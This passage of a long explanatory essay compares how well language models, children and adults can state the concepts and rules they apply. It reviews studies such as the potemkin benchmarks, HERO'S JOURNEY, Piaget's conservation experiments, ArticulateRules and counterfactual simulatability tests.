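Gemini 2.0 Flash had an incoherence score of only 0.09, yet it failed 41% of the generation tasks. It may have been consistently wrong about some concepts, or it may have understood them but missed the extra conditions, which the incoherence test didn't include.

### Does a model agree with its own answers?

The other automated measure starts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and works as follows:

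1. The model answers a question, and the test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five more questions that test the same concept.
3. It answers each of them, then writes a second version of each answer with a subtle error added.
4. In a new query, the same model grades the answers. It should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones.

Mancoridis and colleagues count every unexpected grade as a potemkin and double the rate, as before. The overall result was 0.62, so 31% of the grades were unexpected.

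In one example, a model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, in which one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It answered that the two people were third cousins, then graded this answer as wrong. The grading was mistaken, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, which makes the two third cousins.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a model shows misunderstanding whenever it rejects its own answer. If the answer was wrong, the model misunderstood something when it answered, and if the answer was right, it misunderstood something when it graded. They also argue that 0.62 is a lower bound, since the test misses every case where the model gives a wrong answer and then accepts it.

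This argument works only if every unexpected grade comes from a misunderstanding. The model may instead have written an ambiguous question and read it differently the second time, or failed to add an error when told to, in which case a correct grade counts against it. A model that accepts every answer would score 1 if original and altered answers were equally common, so Gemini's 0.86 might largely reflect a failure to notice subtle errors. The test doesn't establish a minimum rate of misunderstanding, but it does show that a model's correct answer to an exam question is a poor guide to how consistently it handles related questions.

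The two automated measures also rank the models very differently. o3-mini was the most coherent about its own examples (0.03, where lower is better) but did worse than average when grading its own answers (0.66). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least coherent about its examples but scored best at grading its own answers (0.36). If both tests measured a single quality of understanding, we would expect a model that did well on one to do well on the other.

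### Hard tasks and simple slips

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people would fail the same tasks, and their examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make don't show the human rate. The LessWrong post gives a guess that people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time, which seems plausible.

Some of the tasks look hard enough that a person who understood the concepts would still want to work them out on paper. In game theory, for example, a model might have to invent a game in which a player chooses one action with a particular probability at equilibrium, or a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse).

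Some prompts asked for a symmetric game in which no payoff appears twice across both players. This condition seems impossible to meet, because each player's payoffs in a symmetric game are the other's with the roles swapped, so every number appears at least twice. The condition can have affected only a few of the 63 game theory responses, but it suggests that the 71% error rate for generation in game theory partly measures something other than understanding.

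The high error rate for classifying biases has a different weakness as evidence. The correct answer was the majority vote of three psychologists who read each Reddit post. A post may not make clear whether its writer is assuming the worst or has good reason to worry, so a model that disagreed with the majority wasn't necessarily confused about the concept.

The difficulty of the task can't explain all the failures. GPT-4o correctly stated that two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third, then failed to give a possible length for the third side of a triangle whose other sides were 7 and 2, although any number between 5 and 9 would have been correct.

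But failures like this may be slips. When a student is asked to check an answer and spots the mistake at once, a teacher usually concludes that the student understood the concept but was careless. GPT-4o also recognised that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft". Mancoridis and colleagues take this as a sign that something is wrong with the model's concept, but a teacher might take it as a sign that the concept is fine. Their framework assigns each learner one fixed interpretation of a concept, so it can't account for slips.

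In their results with larger keystones, models that did better than chance followed a correct definition with ten correct classifications 19% of the time, rising to 40% when they also had to pass four classification questions first. Even a learner who is right 95% of the time would get ten in a row only 60% of the time. But if errors had been spread randomly at a rate of 27.5%, the models would have done so only about 4% of the time, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain concepts or models. We would expect this if models had acquired some concepts and not others, although some concepts may also have had harder questions.

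### Real but separate abilities

When a model explains a concept correctly but fails to use it, Mancoridis and colleagues call its apparent understanding an illusion. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, suggest that GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme schemes was real but divided, since it could explain the scheme and recognise a violation.

We tend to assume that people draw on the same understanding to explain a concept, apply it and notice mistakes. This assumption is useful because these abilities usually go together in people. Queloz and Beckmann argue that it fails for language models, which contain many parallel mechanisms of varying reliability. They call such models "polyphonic", meaning many-voiced. They compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning and leave notes for the next group, so the jury has to give one verdict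 although no member has seen the whole case. In a model like this, the mechanisms that explain a rhyme scheme may be quite separate from those that choose a word for a poem.

If they're right, a model can have a reliable mechanism for a task and still fail at it. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The mechanism stays inactive because nothing in the case triggers it.
- It is active but works from the wrong input. Keyon Vafa, one of the potemkin researchers, had earlier concluded with colleagues that a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes was very far from having the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the model, and traced its errors to a mechanism that kept track of the taxi's position.
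- Other mechanisms outweigh it. Some models failed almost completely at balancing parentheses until researchers amplified the reliable mechanisms, which raised accuracy to nearly 100%.
- The model has to answer before it has done enough computation.

The taxi and parentheses cases are good evidence that failure doesn't prove the relevant ability is missing, but they don't show that GPT-4o had a working rhyme mechanism for writing poems. Queloz and Beckmann accept that its answers alone can't establish whether it had one, and nobody has traced what happened inside the model when it chose "soft".

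The potemkin results give some evidence against the last explanation, a lack of computation. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before answering, while DeepSeek-V3 does not. R1 did somewhat better than V3 at classification (a potemkin rate of 0.47 against 0.57), but no better at generation (0.39 against 0.38) and worse at editing (0.52 against 0.36).

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, meaning how accurate and general its mechanisms are, from how strongly that understanding influences what the model does. The same uneven test scores can come from a shallow understanding that strongly influences behavior or from a deep understanding that influences it only weakly. In the first case, the model needs to learn more about the concept, while in the second it needs to make better use of what it has learned.

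The disagreement with Mancoridis and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Queloz and Beckmann say a model understands what it is doing in a particular case only if reliable mechanisms, correctly applied, control its output. GPT-4o didn't meet this standard when it chose "soft". They also call it "a further empirical question" whether the ability to explain carries over to the ability to perform. So a teacher or engineer who accepts either account has the same reason not to trust a model's poems just because its definitions are correct.

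### Stating a rule and playing by it

The potemkin tests used concepts already covered in the models' training. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) instead had models learn new rules from examples, in a set of text adventure games called HERO'S JOURNEY. In a typical game, a warrior has to defeat a guardian, and a hidden rule determines which weapon will work. For example, the guardian's class might determine the weapon's size, and its role might determine the weapon's colour. The player reads accounts of earlier adventures, which contain enough information to identify the rule, along with four misleading accounts that follow no pattern. The player then has to buy a weapon, travel to the guardian and fight. In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines extra steps instead, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

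The players got separate scores for play and for stating the rule. The play score is the share of games won multiplied by the player's efficiency in those games:

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options and t is the attempt on which the player succeeded. With five possible weapons, a player who succeeds on the first attempt scores 1, one who needs two attempts scores 0.375, and one who needs all five scores 0.

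Zheng and colleagues had an AI model, Qwen3.5-27B, compare each stated rule with the true rule and score it 0, 1 or 2. To check the model's scoring, two people independently scored 99 of the rules, 33 from each score level. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.795 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.79 between the model and each person, so the model's scores matched each person's about as well as the two people's scores matched each other. Qwen was also one of the players, but its stated rules got some of the lowest scores, so there's no sign that the scoring favoured its own rules.

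The averages below are calculated from the published scores for the eight tasks, with the stated-rule scores converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Player | Play | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| People | 0.64 | 0.71 |

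All six models scored higher for play than for stating the rule, which is the opposite of the potemkin gap. People scored slightly higher for stating the rule than for play.

However, a player can do fairly well at these games by guessing. A player who ignored the accounts and tried the options in random order, without repeats, would average about 0.34 for play. Four of the six models scored lower, so their overall play scores aren't evidence that they knew rules they couldn't state. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini clearly did better than guessing on some tasks. When the rule determined the weapon's size and colour, they scored 0.91 and 0.93, while a guesser would score 0.23.

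A model scored higher for its stated rule than for its play in only 7 of the 48 combinations of model and task. The clearest case was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.42 for stating the rule and 0.03 for play on one task. In that task, the guardian's class determined an extra action and its role determined when to do it. No model scored above 0.12 for play on this task, far below what guessing would achieve, while people averaged 0.57. The models probably had trouble carrying out the steps as well as finding the rule.

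Zheng and colleagues tested this directly by asking two models to name the right weapon or steps in a single reply. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 0.10 higher than its play score on the weapon tasks and 0.27 higher on the tasks with extra steps. The scoring may explain part of this difference, since each failed attempt lowers the play score. Qwen had a similar gap on the weapon tasks, but on the tasks with extra steps it did better by playing, which let it learn from failed attempts.

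The human results come from only seven people, who each tried one version of a subset of the tasks. Unlike the potemkin study, though, they show people failing to use rules they could state. Some who had identified the rule still lost points by mistyping a name or going to the wrong place, which were plainly slips. Stating the rule well was also more closely correlated with good play in people (0.85) than in models (0.54). This fits the idea that a good explanation is better evidence about a person than about a model, though seven people are too few to establish it.

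### Has the gap shrunk?

The potemkin rates come from models that developers have long since replaced, so they are not reliable estimates for the models of late 2026. Newer studies use different tasks, so we can't use them to measure how much the gap has changed. Some reasoning models from 2025 already had a small gap on ConceptARC, where o3 got only 4% of the text grids wrong after stating the intended rule. HERO'S JOURNEY includes newer models, but GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash are smaller versions of their developers' models, and each reply was limited to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. Stronger models with more tokens for reasoning might do much better.

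*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests two models on Hotelling markets, a standard economics problem in which competing sellers choose where to locate. Across five versions of the prompt, the older model, GPT-4.1-mini, described a correct strategy in 19% to 33% of cases but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. The newer model, GPT-5-mini, described correct strategies about as often (15% to 37%) and carried them out in 7% to 26% of cases.

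With one prompt, GPT-5-mini's rates for describing and carrying out a correct strategy were both 25.9%, and the study concludes that the gap between them had closed. But its table lists a gap of 14.8% for that prompt. The table most likely counts the cases in which the model described a correct strategy but didn't follow it. If so, GPT-5-mini failed to carry out 28 of the 36 strategies it described correctly across the five prompts, compared with 36 of 37 for GPT-4.1-mini. The newer model improved, but it made some of its correct moves after describing the wrong strategy.

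## Can a learner use a concept correctly without being able to explain it?

In the Hotelling markets, GPT-5-mini sometimes made the right move after describing the wrong strategy. Child psychologists argued for decades about a similar mismatch in children, and much of the debate concerned experiments with a glass of water.

### The poured water

The psychologist Jean Piaget tested whether children understand conservation, the idea that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. An examiner fills two identical glasses to the same level, pours the water from one into a tall, thin glass, and asks whether the two amounts are still the same. Children under about six usually say that one glass now has more. If a child says the amounts are the same but can't say why, it isn't obvious whether that child should pass the test.

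Piaget wanted children to give reasons as well as answers. According to *The Years 2 Through 11*, he had to rely on what they said because he usually studied abstract concepts that children can't easily show by handling objects. He also thought that a child could give a correct answer without understanding it. *Learning, Development, and Education* describes a child who has learned that an object's weight stays the same but may not know why or be able to apply the rule to other objects. In Piaget's view, a child who truly conserves sees that the amount has to stay the same.

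Piaget's examiners also challenged children's answers with countersuggestions, such as pointing out how high the water now stands. They assumed that a child with a firm grasp of conservation wouldn't give way. But Lourenço (2019) found that children were more likely to give way to an unexplained countersuggestion from a seemingly knowledgeable adult than to a reasoned one from an imaginary child. A child who gives way may therefore just be deferring to an adult.

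In 1973 the psychologist Charles Brainerd argued that requiring explanations makes the test too strict, because a child may have a concept without being able to put it into words. The choice of criterion can also change what researchers conclude about development. They disagreed, for example, about whether children learn that the amount of water stays the same when it is poured (identity conservation) before they learn that it still matches the amount in a second glass (equivalence conservation). Brainerd and Hooper (1975), in *A methodological analysis of developmental studies of identity conservation and equivalence conservation*, blamed the conflicting results on two probable errors: requiring explanations and testing children who were too old. Requiring explanations could hide the order in which children learn the two concepts. A child who judges identity correctly at five and equivalence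 at six, but can't explain either until seven, will seem to have learned both at seven.

Accepting judgments alone has the opposite problem, because it gives credit to learners who used a shortcut. Chapman and Lindenberger (1992), in *Transitivity Judgments, Memory for Premises, and Models of Children's Reasoning*, discuss their experiment on a different concept, transitivity, which means that if stick A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. In one version of the task, the sticks lay in order of length, and children tended to say that A was longer because it was on the right. In the other version, position gave no clue, and children tended to cite the two comparisons. The first version was also easier, and adding comparisons affected performance only in the second. So the children's reasons seem to have described how they reached their answers, and a researcher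 who recorded only judgments would have missed the difference.

Brainerd and Valerie Reyna disagreed, arguing that a child who uses the position of the sticks may still be able to reason transitively, just as someone who uses a scratch pad may still be able to add. Chapman and Lindenberger thought using the positions was more like being given piles of objects and finding the total by counting instead of adding. On their view, the positions let the child solve a different problem, as well as reducing the load on memory.

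Chapman and Lindenberger distinguished two abilities, drawing an inference privately and justifying a statement to someone else, and treated the relation between them as an open question. They didn't claim that explanations are a good measure of logical ability. In earlier work, Chapman and Lindenberger (1989) studied children's spoken arguments in their own right, instead of treating them as signs of a hidden mental process. Distinguishing the two abilities seems like the right way to settle much of the dispute. A child who judges correctly on well-chosen problems can draw the inference, and a researcher who also requires an explanation is testing for both abilities.

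### Feedback on answers improved the reasons too

A 1972 experiment suggests that judging and explaining are not entirely separate, and that training one can affect the other. In *Reinforcement and reversibility in quantity conservation acquisition*, Brainerd tested 52 first-graders in Ontario with an average age of six years and three months. Twelve already conserved quantity. The other 40 got almost every question wrong, and Brainerd randomly assigned half of them to training.

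Each trained child watched more pouring and answered 12 questions, and the experimenter said "you're right" or "you're wrong" after each answer. Nobody asked for reasons during training or gave any. The control group answered the same questions without feedback. All the children then took a final test with 12 questions, half about water and half about dried peas, and had to explain each answer. The table gives the average number of answers of each kind.

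| Group | Correct judgments | "You could pour it back" | "This one is wider" | Inadequate explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (20 children) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 11.60 |
| Trained (20 children) | 10.00 | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.35 |
| Already conserved (12 children) | 11.66 | 2.17 | 7.17 | 2.50 |

Fifteen of the 20 trained children got all 12 judgments right, and 15 gave at least some explanations that Brainerd counted as adequate, although none had done so before training.

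However, the two amounts in the training were always equal, so a child who learned to answer "same" every time would get a perfect score on both the water and the peas. Two results suggest that most of the children learned more than this. In a further test, hidden false bottoms in some of the glasses made the amount of water seem to change. The trained children gave the conserving answer to an average of only 2.85 of the 6 questions, about the same as the 3.08 for children who had conserved from the start. A child who had only learned to say "same" would have had no reason to stop. Trained children also mentioned pouring the water back when they explained their answers, which a habit of saying "same" wouldn't lead them to do. In this case, the explanations provided evidence of understanding that the judgments alone could not.

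The explanations also differed between two groups with similar accuracy. Trained children mostly said that the water could go back into its original glass, while children who already conserved mostly compared the shapes of the glasses. Brainerd suggested that children may grasp reversibility earlier. But the counts depend heavily on his scoring. He accepted "This one is fat, but this one is skinny", which only describes the glasses, and he had no category for the argument that nothing was added or taken away. In Lourenço's study, children who conserved often used that argument and hardly ever mentioned reversing the change.

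The results also support Brainerd's later complaint that requiring explanations is too strict. The children who already conserved answered correctly 97% of the time, but about a fifth of their explanations were inadequate. Requiring a good reason for every answer would have failed some children who needed no training.

Other training studies had similar results. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, describe one in which children learned to conserve by watching others take the test. The newly trained children tended to explain that nothing had been added or subtracted, while the children they had watched tended to say that the change was reversible or that one dimension made up for another, so the learners weren't just copying what they had heard. In another study, four- and five-year-olds did much better at conserving number when the experimenter called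 the objects an "army" or a "forest" instead of "soldiers" or "trees", and they could explain their answers.

Since such small changes work, Gelman and Baillargeon argue that young children must already have at least part of the concept. Brainerd's feedback may mainly have told the children what the question meant. If so, the children could understand more than their wrong judgments and poor explanations before training suggested.

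### Knowing how and knowing that

The conservation dispute resembles an older one in philosophy. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first and then following it. A person can also consult a rule well or badly, and might, for example, pick one that doesn't fit the situation. If consulting a rule well required consulting another rule, the person would need a third rule for consulting the second, and so on, and could never start.

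Ryle gives the example of a boy who learns chess by watching others play. The boy can't recite the rules, but he makes legal moves and protests when his opponent makes an illegal one. Ryle says that this boy knows how to play, and that a boy who could only recite the rules would not know how.

Some philosophers think that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that to know how to ride a bicycle is to know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride. But they didn't require the rider to be able to describe it. So whether or not knowing how is a kind of knowing that, a learner can have practical knowledge without being able to explain it. A tester can look for the sort of evidence that Ryle's boy provides, including whether the learner notices other people's mistakes.

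Piaget thought that understanding conservation means knowing that the amount must stay the same. If he was right, a child who reliably gives the right answer might still lack part of that understanding. Or the child might know that the amount must stay the same but be unable to say so.

### Learning without words

Experiments on implicit learning, meaning learning without awareness of what one has learned, test how well people can use rules they can't explain. In 1967 the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorise strings of letters that looked random but were generated by an artificial grammar, a diagram of permitted paths from one letter to the next. He then told the participants that the strings followed rules and asked them to sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. The participants did much better than chance but could say little about the rules.

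In one task, a light appears in one of several positions and the participant presses the matching key as fast as possible. Participants aren't told that the positions follow a repeating pattern, but they get faster as it repeats. Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer found in 1987 that patients with severe memory loss also got faster, although they didn't notice the pattern.

How much these experiments show depends on how the researchers collected the verbal reports. An open question at the end, such as "What were the rules?", is a demanding test because people may have forgotten what they noticed, or may not mention hunches they aren't sure of. Researchers can also use less demanding tests. They can ask people to predict the next light, or ask how confident they are in each answer and check whether they beat chance even when they say they are guessing. People who report no pattern can sometimes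 still predict part of the sequence.

In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues repeated the grammar experiment but had people mark the letters that made each string acceptable or unacceptable. The marks accounted for their accuracy quite well. It seems that many participants were relying on fragments, such as pairs of letters that often went together, and knew which ones they were using. They couldn't state the grammar because they hadn't learned it. A researcher who compares their reports only with the true rules will wrongly conclude that they can't explain what they do. They can explain it fairly well, but they aren't doing what the researcher had in mind.

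In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John argued from cases like this that before concluding that people have learned something they can't report, researchers should check that they asked about the information people used, and that the question was as sensitive to that information as the task itself. Few of the classic experiments clearly pass both checks. It's still plausible that people learn some things they can't put into words, but these experiments are weaker evidence for it than they first appear.

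### People who remember examples and people who find the rule

A learner may also sort new cases by comparing them with remembered ones, and so have no rule to report. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* (Herzog and Goldwater, 2025) reviews experiments that separate people who do this, called exemplar learners, from people who look for a rule.

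In one of these experiments, Mark McDaniel and colleagues taught people to predict one number from another. The correct answers formed a V shape, but the training examples all came from near the bottom of the V. Suppose the answer is twice the input's distance from 100 and the training inputs run from 80 to 120. For an input of 110, everyone learns to say about 20. For an input of 150, a rule learner says 100, while an exemplar learner says something like 40, the highest answer seen in training. Both kinds of learner did well within the training range, so the researchers couldn't tell them apart by their training scores.

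Another experiment used pairs of shapes and strings of letters. In the letter task, the last letter of each string determined its category, but people could also get full marks in training by memorising the strings. On new items, people who reported finding a rule used it, and those who reported memorising went by overall resemblance to the training items. Their reports matched their behaviour much better than in the grammar experiments, perhaps because a rule about the last letter is easy to state, and because "I memorised them" is an accurate explanation that requires no rule.

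In university biology and chemistry courses, rule learners and example learners did equally well on exam questions about material they had already seen, but rule learners did better when they had to apply it to something new. Herzog and Goldwater gave people five learning tasks and three tests of working memory, and found a general tendency towards rules or examples that was unrelated to working memory. The tendency isn't fixed, since people combine both strategies and may switch when one isn't working.

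Whether an exemplar learner has the intended concept depends on which cases the teacher cares about. Someone who has memorised a hundred varied squares will recognise nearly any square by its resemblance to one of them, but someone who has memorised ten red squares may not. If the learner explains a choice by saying "it looks like the ones you showed me", the teacher knows to test unusual examples.

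### Rules that GPT-3 followed but couldn't state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, tested whether language models can use a rule without being able to state it. Their test, ArticulateRules, has 29 types of simple rule for labelling strings of five words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Two separate tasks each give the model labelled strings. In one it has to label a new string, and in the other it has to state the rule.

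The researchers also altered the strings in 15 ways to check that a model was following the intended rule. If the rule was to look for "paris", for example, a string might contain "parisian" instead. Other alterations misspelled a word, split it with a space or replaced it with its translation.

Researchers gave GPT-3, a model from 2020, extra training on labelled strings. It became at least 95% accurate on ten types of rule, on both ordinary and altered strings. When they asked it to state the rules in 200 cases, it got none right. Each prompt included 32 labelled examples, although 16 had been enough for a person to work out even the most complex rule. Training on correct explanations of other rules hardly helped.

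GPT-4, from 2023, did far better without extra training. For each model, the researchers chose the three types of rule it classified best from examples in its prompt.

| Model | Ordinary strings | Altered strings | Choosing between two rules | Stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

The 72% is therefore GPT-4's score on its best types of rule, and its score on all 29 might well be lower. The comparison is still striking, because the two models classified the strings almost equally well. GPT-4's developers had also trained it to follow instructions, while GPT-3 was a base model, which only continues text. Sherburn and colleagues think this explains part of the gap but not all of it, since GPT-3 still did badly after they trained it themselves.

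A model could pass this test without reporting how it labels strings. Because the examples are in the prompt, it could work out a rule from them when asked, as an outside observer would, regardless of how it had labeled the strings. The researchers therefore treat a correct statement of the rule as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

### GPT-4 and the "wudsy" objects

A later experiment, in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), compared GPT-4's stated rules with its own choices as well as with the true rules. In the task, taken from an earlier study of people, the learner sees objects of different sizes, colours and shapes and has to work out which ones are "wudsy", a made-up word. For 34 of the 112 rules, the answer depends only on the object's own features, as in "circle or blue". For the other 78, it can also depend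 on the other objects in the set, as in "the same colour as another object".

For each new set of objects, GPT-4 stated its current rule and then labelled the objects. The researchers turned each stated rule into code to find the labels it implied. For the simpler rules, GPT-4's labels matched its stated rule 96% of the time. It labelled 93% of the objects correctly in the last quarter of the task, the same as people, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44% of cases. For the rules about sets, its labels matched its stated rule about as often in the sample the researchers checked, but it never arrived at the true rule.

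Some of GPT-4's wrong rules were close. When the true rule was "blue or green", it proposed green objects plus blue triangles and rectangles, which left out only blue circles and fitted 95% of the labels it had seen. Others were long lists of features that fitted badly. When the true rule was "the same colour as another object", it proposed large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that weren't green, which fitted 39% of the labels.

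A grader who compared GPT-4's explanations with the true rule would mark most of them wrong, although nearly all of them matched the labels it gave. Unlike GPT-3, GPT-4 failed because it had found the wrong rule, not because it couldn't put the rule into words. However, GPT-4 wrote each rule before the labels, so it may have used the written rule to produce them. Loo and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the agreement is that the rules and labels came from a common representation, but the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 could report a rule it had already been using before it wrote the rule down.

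People seem to have had more trouble explaining their rules than GPT-4 did. Participants in the earlier study described their rules, but the researchers reported that these descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules people seemed to be applying. They didn't analyse the descriptions further, so we don't know how often people found the true rule.

GPT-3's complete failure isn't typical of later models. When the three reasoning models from 2025 got a ConceptARC grid right from text, their rule was missing, unclear or inconsistent with the demonstrations in only 6% to 10% of cases. The newer models in HERO'S JOURNEY were better at playing than at stating the rules, but trial and error may explain part of that gap.

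### Why an explanation can fail

A learner that answers correctly but explains badly may lack the concept and be using a shortcut. It may have the concept but be unable to access what produces its answers when it tries to explain them. It may know what it is doing but lack the words. Or the concept may have no short verbal rule that anyone could give. A teacher can begin to distinguish these cases with two further tests.

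| Why the explanation fails | New cases that rule out shortcuts | Choosing the rule from a list |
|---|---|---|
| No concept | Fails | Fails, or picks the shortcut |
| No access to the concept | Passes | May do no better than chance |
| No vocabulary | Passes | Passes, if the learner understands the options |
| No short verbal rule | Passes | No option is quite right |

GPT-3's results don't fit into any one row. If it had lacked only the words to state the rule, it should have been able to recognise the right one, but after training on the strings it beat chance for only about half of the ten types of rule. Some training on this kind of question, using other rules, raised that to nine of the ten, so part of the problem was probably the format of the question. GPT-3 may also have lacked some of the concepts. When Sherburn and colleagues trained a version only on strings without special formatting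 and then tested it on strings with it, its accuracy stayed above 90% for only three of the ten types. A model that had acquired the concept "contains the word 'lizard'" shouldn't have much trouble when the word is in bold.

Choosing correctly in the second test doesn't prove that the learner knew the rule while sorting. A learner with no access to its concept could infer the rule from how it has sorted the figures so far, just as a spectator could. Failing is more informative, provided that the learner understood the question.

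A lack of vocabulary is the easiest cause of poor explanations to fix. A child can pour the water back instead of describing the action, and a student can draw a diagram or answer in a first language. Missing vocabulary is also easy to mistake for a lack of understanding, as when AI graders underrated the physics explanations of students who wrote poorly.

Some concepts can't be stated briefly, and a count shows that most possible sorting rules can't either. The 1,024 kinds of figure in the earlier example can be sorted in 2^1024 ways, a number with 309 digits. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives only 10,000^20 = 10^80 sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense. So hardly any of the possible rules can be stated in 20 words, and the same is true of 70 words. Teachers mostly choose concepts that people can talk about, which is why "square" has a definition. But a network trained on millions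 of photographs may sort them by a rule that doesn't fit in a sentence, just as people can't give a rule for recognising a friend's face.

When a concept has no short rule, the teacher can ask for something other than a definition. A learner that can't define "game" may still be able to give examples, say which of two borderline cases is closer to a game, and object when someone misuses the word, as Ryle's chess player objects to an illegal move.

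## Does the explanation describe the rule the learner follows?

A language model can learn from its training text which reason people usually give for an answer, and repeat that reason regardless of how it reached the answer itself. A grader may then mark the explanation as correct even if it describes only other people's reasoning. To find out whether the explanation also describes the model's reasoning, a tester has to compare it with what the model does.

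### People misreport their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

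In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to answer Tide when the researchers later asked them to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe what caused a choice, and instead name a cause that seems plausible for that kind of choice. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who knew only a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the people in it. Self-reports can still be right on this view, since the plausible cause is often the real one. A shopper who said that the last pair felt softest may even have described the feeling accurately, and been wrong only about what caused it. But the comparison with outsiders sets a demanding standard, that a self-explanation should reveal something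 an outsider couldn't have guessed.

### Predicting the answers to new cases

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The explanation implies that it will also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?". If it answers "no", it is right about penguins, but its explanation poorly predicted how it answers questions about birds. If it answers "yes", it is wrong about penguins, but its explanation passes the test because it predicted the answer. Similarly, a learner that sorts by colour and says so will pass, even though its rule is a shortcut rather than the intended concept.

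The example comes from Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, who call this property counterfactual simulatability. On yes-or-no questions, their test works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write ten new questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. Human readers work out what the explanation implies about each new question, and set aside those for which it implies nothing.
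4. The model answers the remaining questions.

The main score, precision, is the share of the remaining questions on which the model's answer matches the readers' prediction:

precision = correct predictions / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

GPT-4, a 2023 model, had a precision of 81% when it reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained afterwards. GPT-3.5 scored 77% both ways. Guessing would give about 50%. When people wrote explanations and then answered new questions themselves, their precision was 91.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 on the same questions. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models defend the answer they hadn't chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

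In one of its misses, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes, because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. It then said that it isn't hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. The first explanation was coherent and accurate, so a grader would have had little reason to mark it down, but it misled readers about what GPT-4 would say next.

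This seems to be common. The correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it was only 0.012. Two people's ratings of the same explanations had a correlation of 0.388, so random ratings don't explain the low figure. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more predictive.

Readers can mispredict a model's answer even when its explanation is faithful. If a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks, readers will expect it to answer yes when asked whether pigs can. But if the model wrongly believes pigs eat only plants, it will answer no while still following its stated rule. Chen and colleagues told readers to rely on their own general knowledge anyway, because checking the model's beliefs for every question would take too long.

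The choice of new cases matters more. If the new figures come from the original pile, the explanation "it has four equal sides" will correctly predict every answer of a learner that actually sorts by colour. The same caution applies to the ConceptARC result that more than 90% of the grids examined fitted the model's stated rule.

### What does the explanation add?

A reader can often guess a model's answer without any explanation, so the explanations may contribute little to a precision of 80%. To account for this, Hase and colleagues had earlier measured how much more often a reader predicts the model's answer with the explanation than without it. Their reader was a language model, and it predicted the same answer that the explanation was about.

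This creates another problem, which is that the explanation may simply give the answer away. If a model says that someone who runs too hard is "likely to be exhausted", the reader doesn't need to understand anything to predict the answer "exhaustion". Hase and colleagues call this leakage, and count an explanation as leaking if the reader can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. By their estimate, about 85% of the explanations that people wrote for one set of common-sense questions leak. Throwing out all of these would leave very little to study, so the researchers kept them but limited their influence:

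leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose that 85 of 100 explanations leak, and that the reader is right 60% of the time without an explanation. The leaking explanations raise this to 100%, a gain of 40 percentage points, while the other 15 make no difference. The ordinary average gain is 34 points, but the adjusted score is 20 because each group counts for half. Even that may be too high, since the whole gain comes from the leaking explanations.

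Asking about new cases makes leakage less of a problem, because the explanation no longer contains the answer that the reader has to predict. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combined new cases with a comparison to no explanation. They tested 18 models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical question, the model read a short description of a patient and decided whether the patient had heart disease. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a second patient, taken from the same medical records, who differed in no more than two respects. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

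normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

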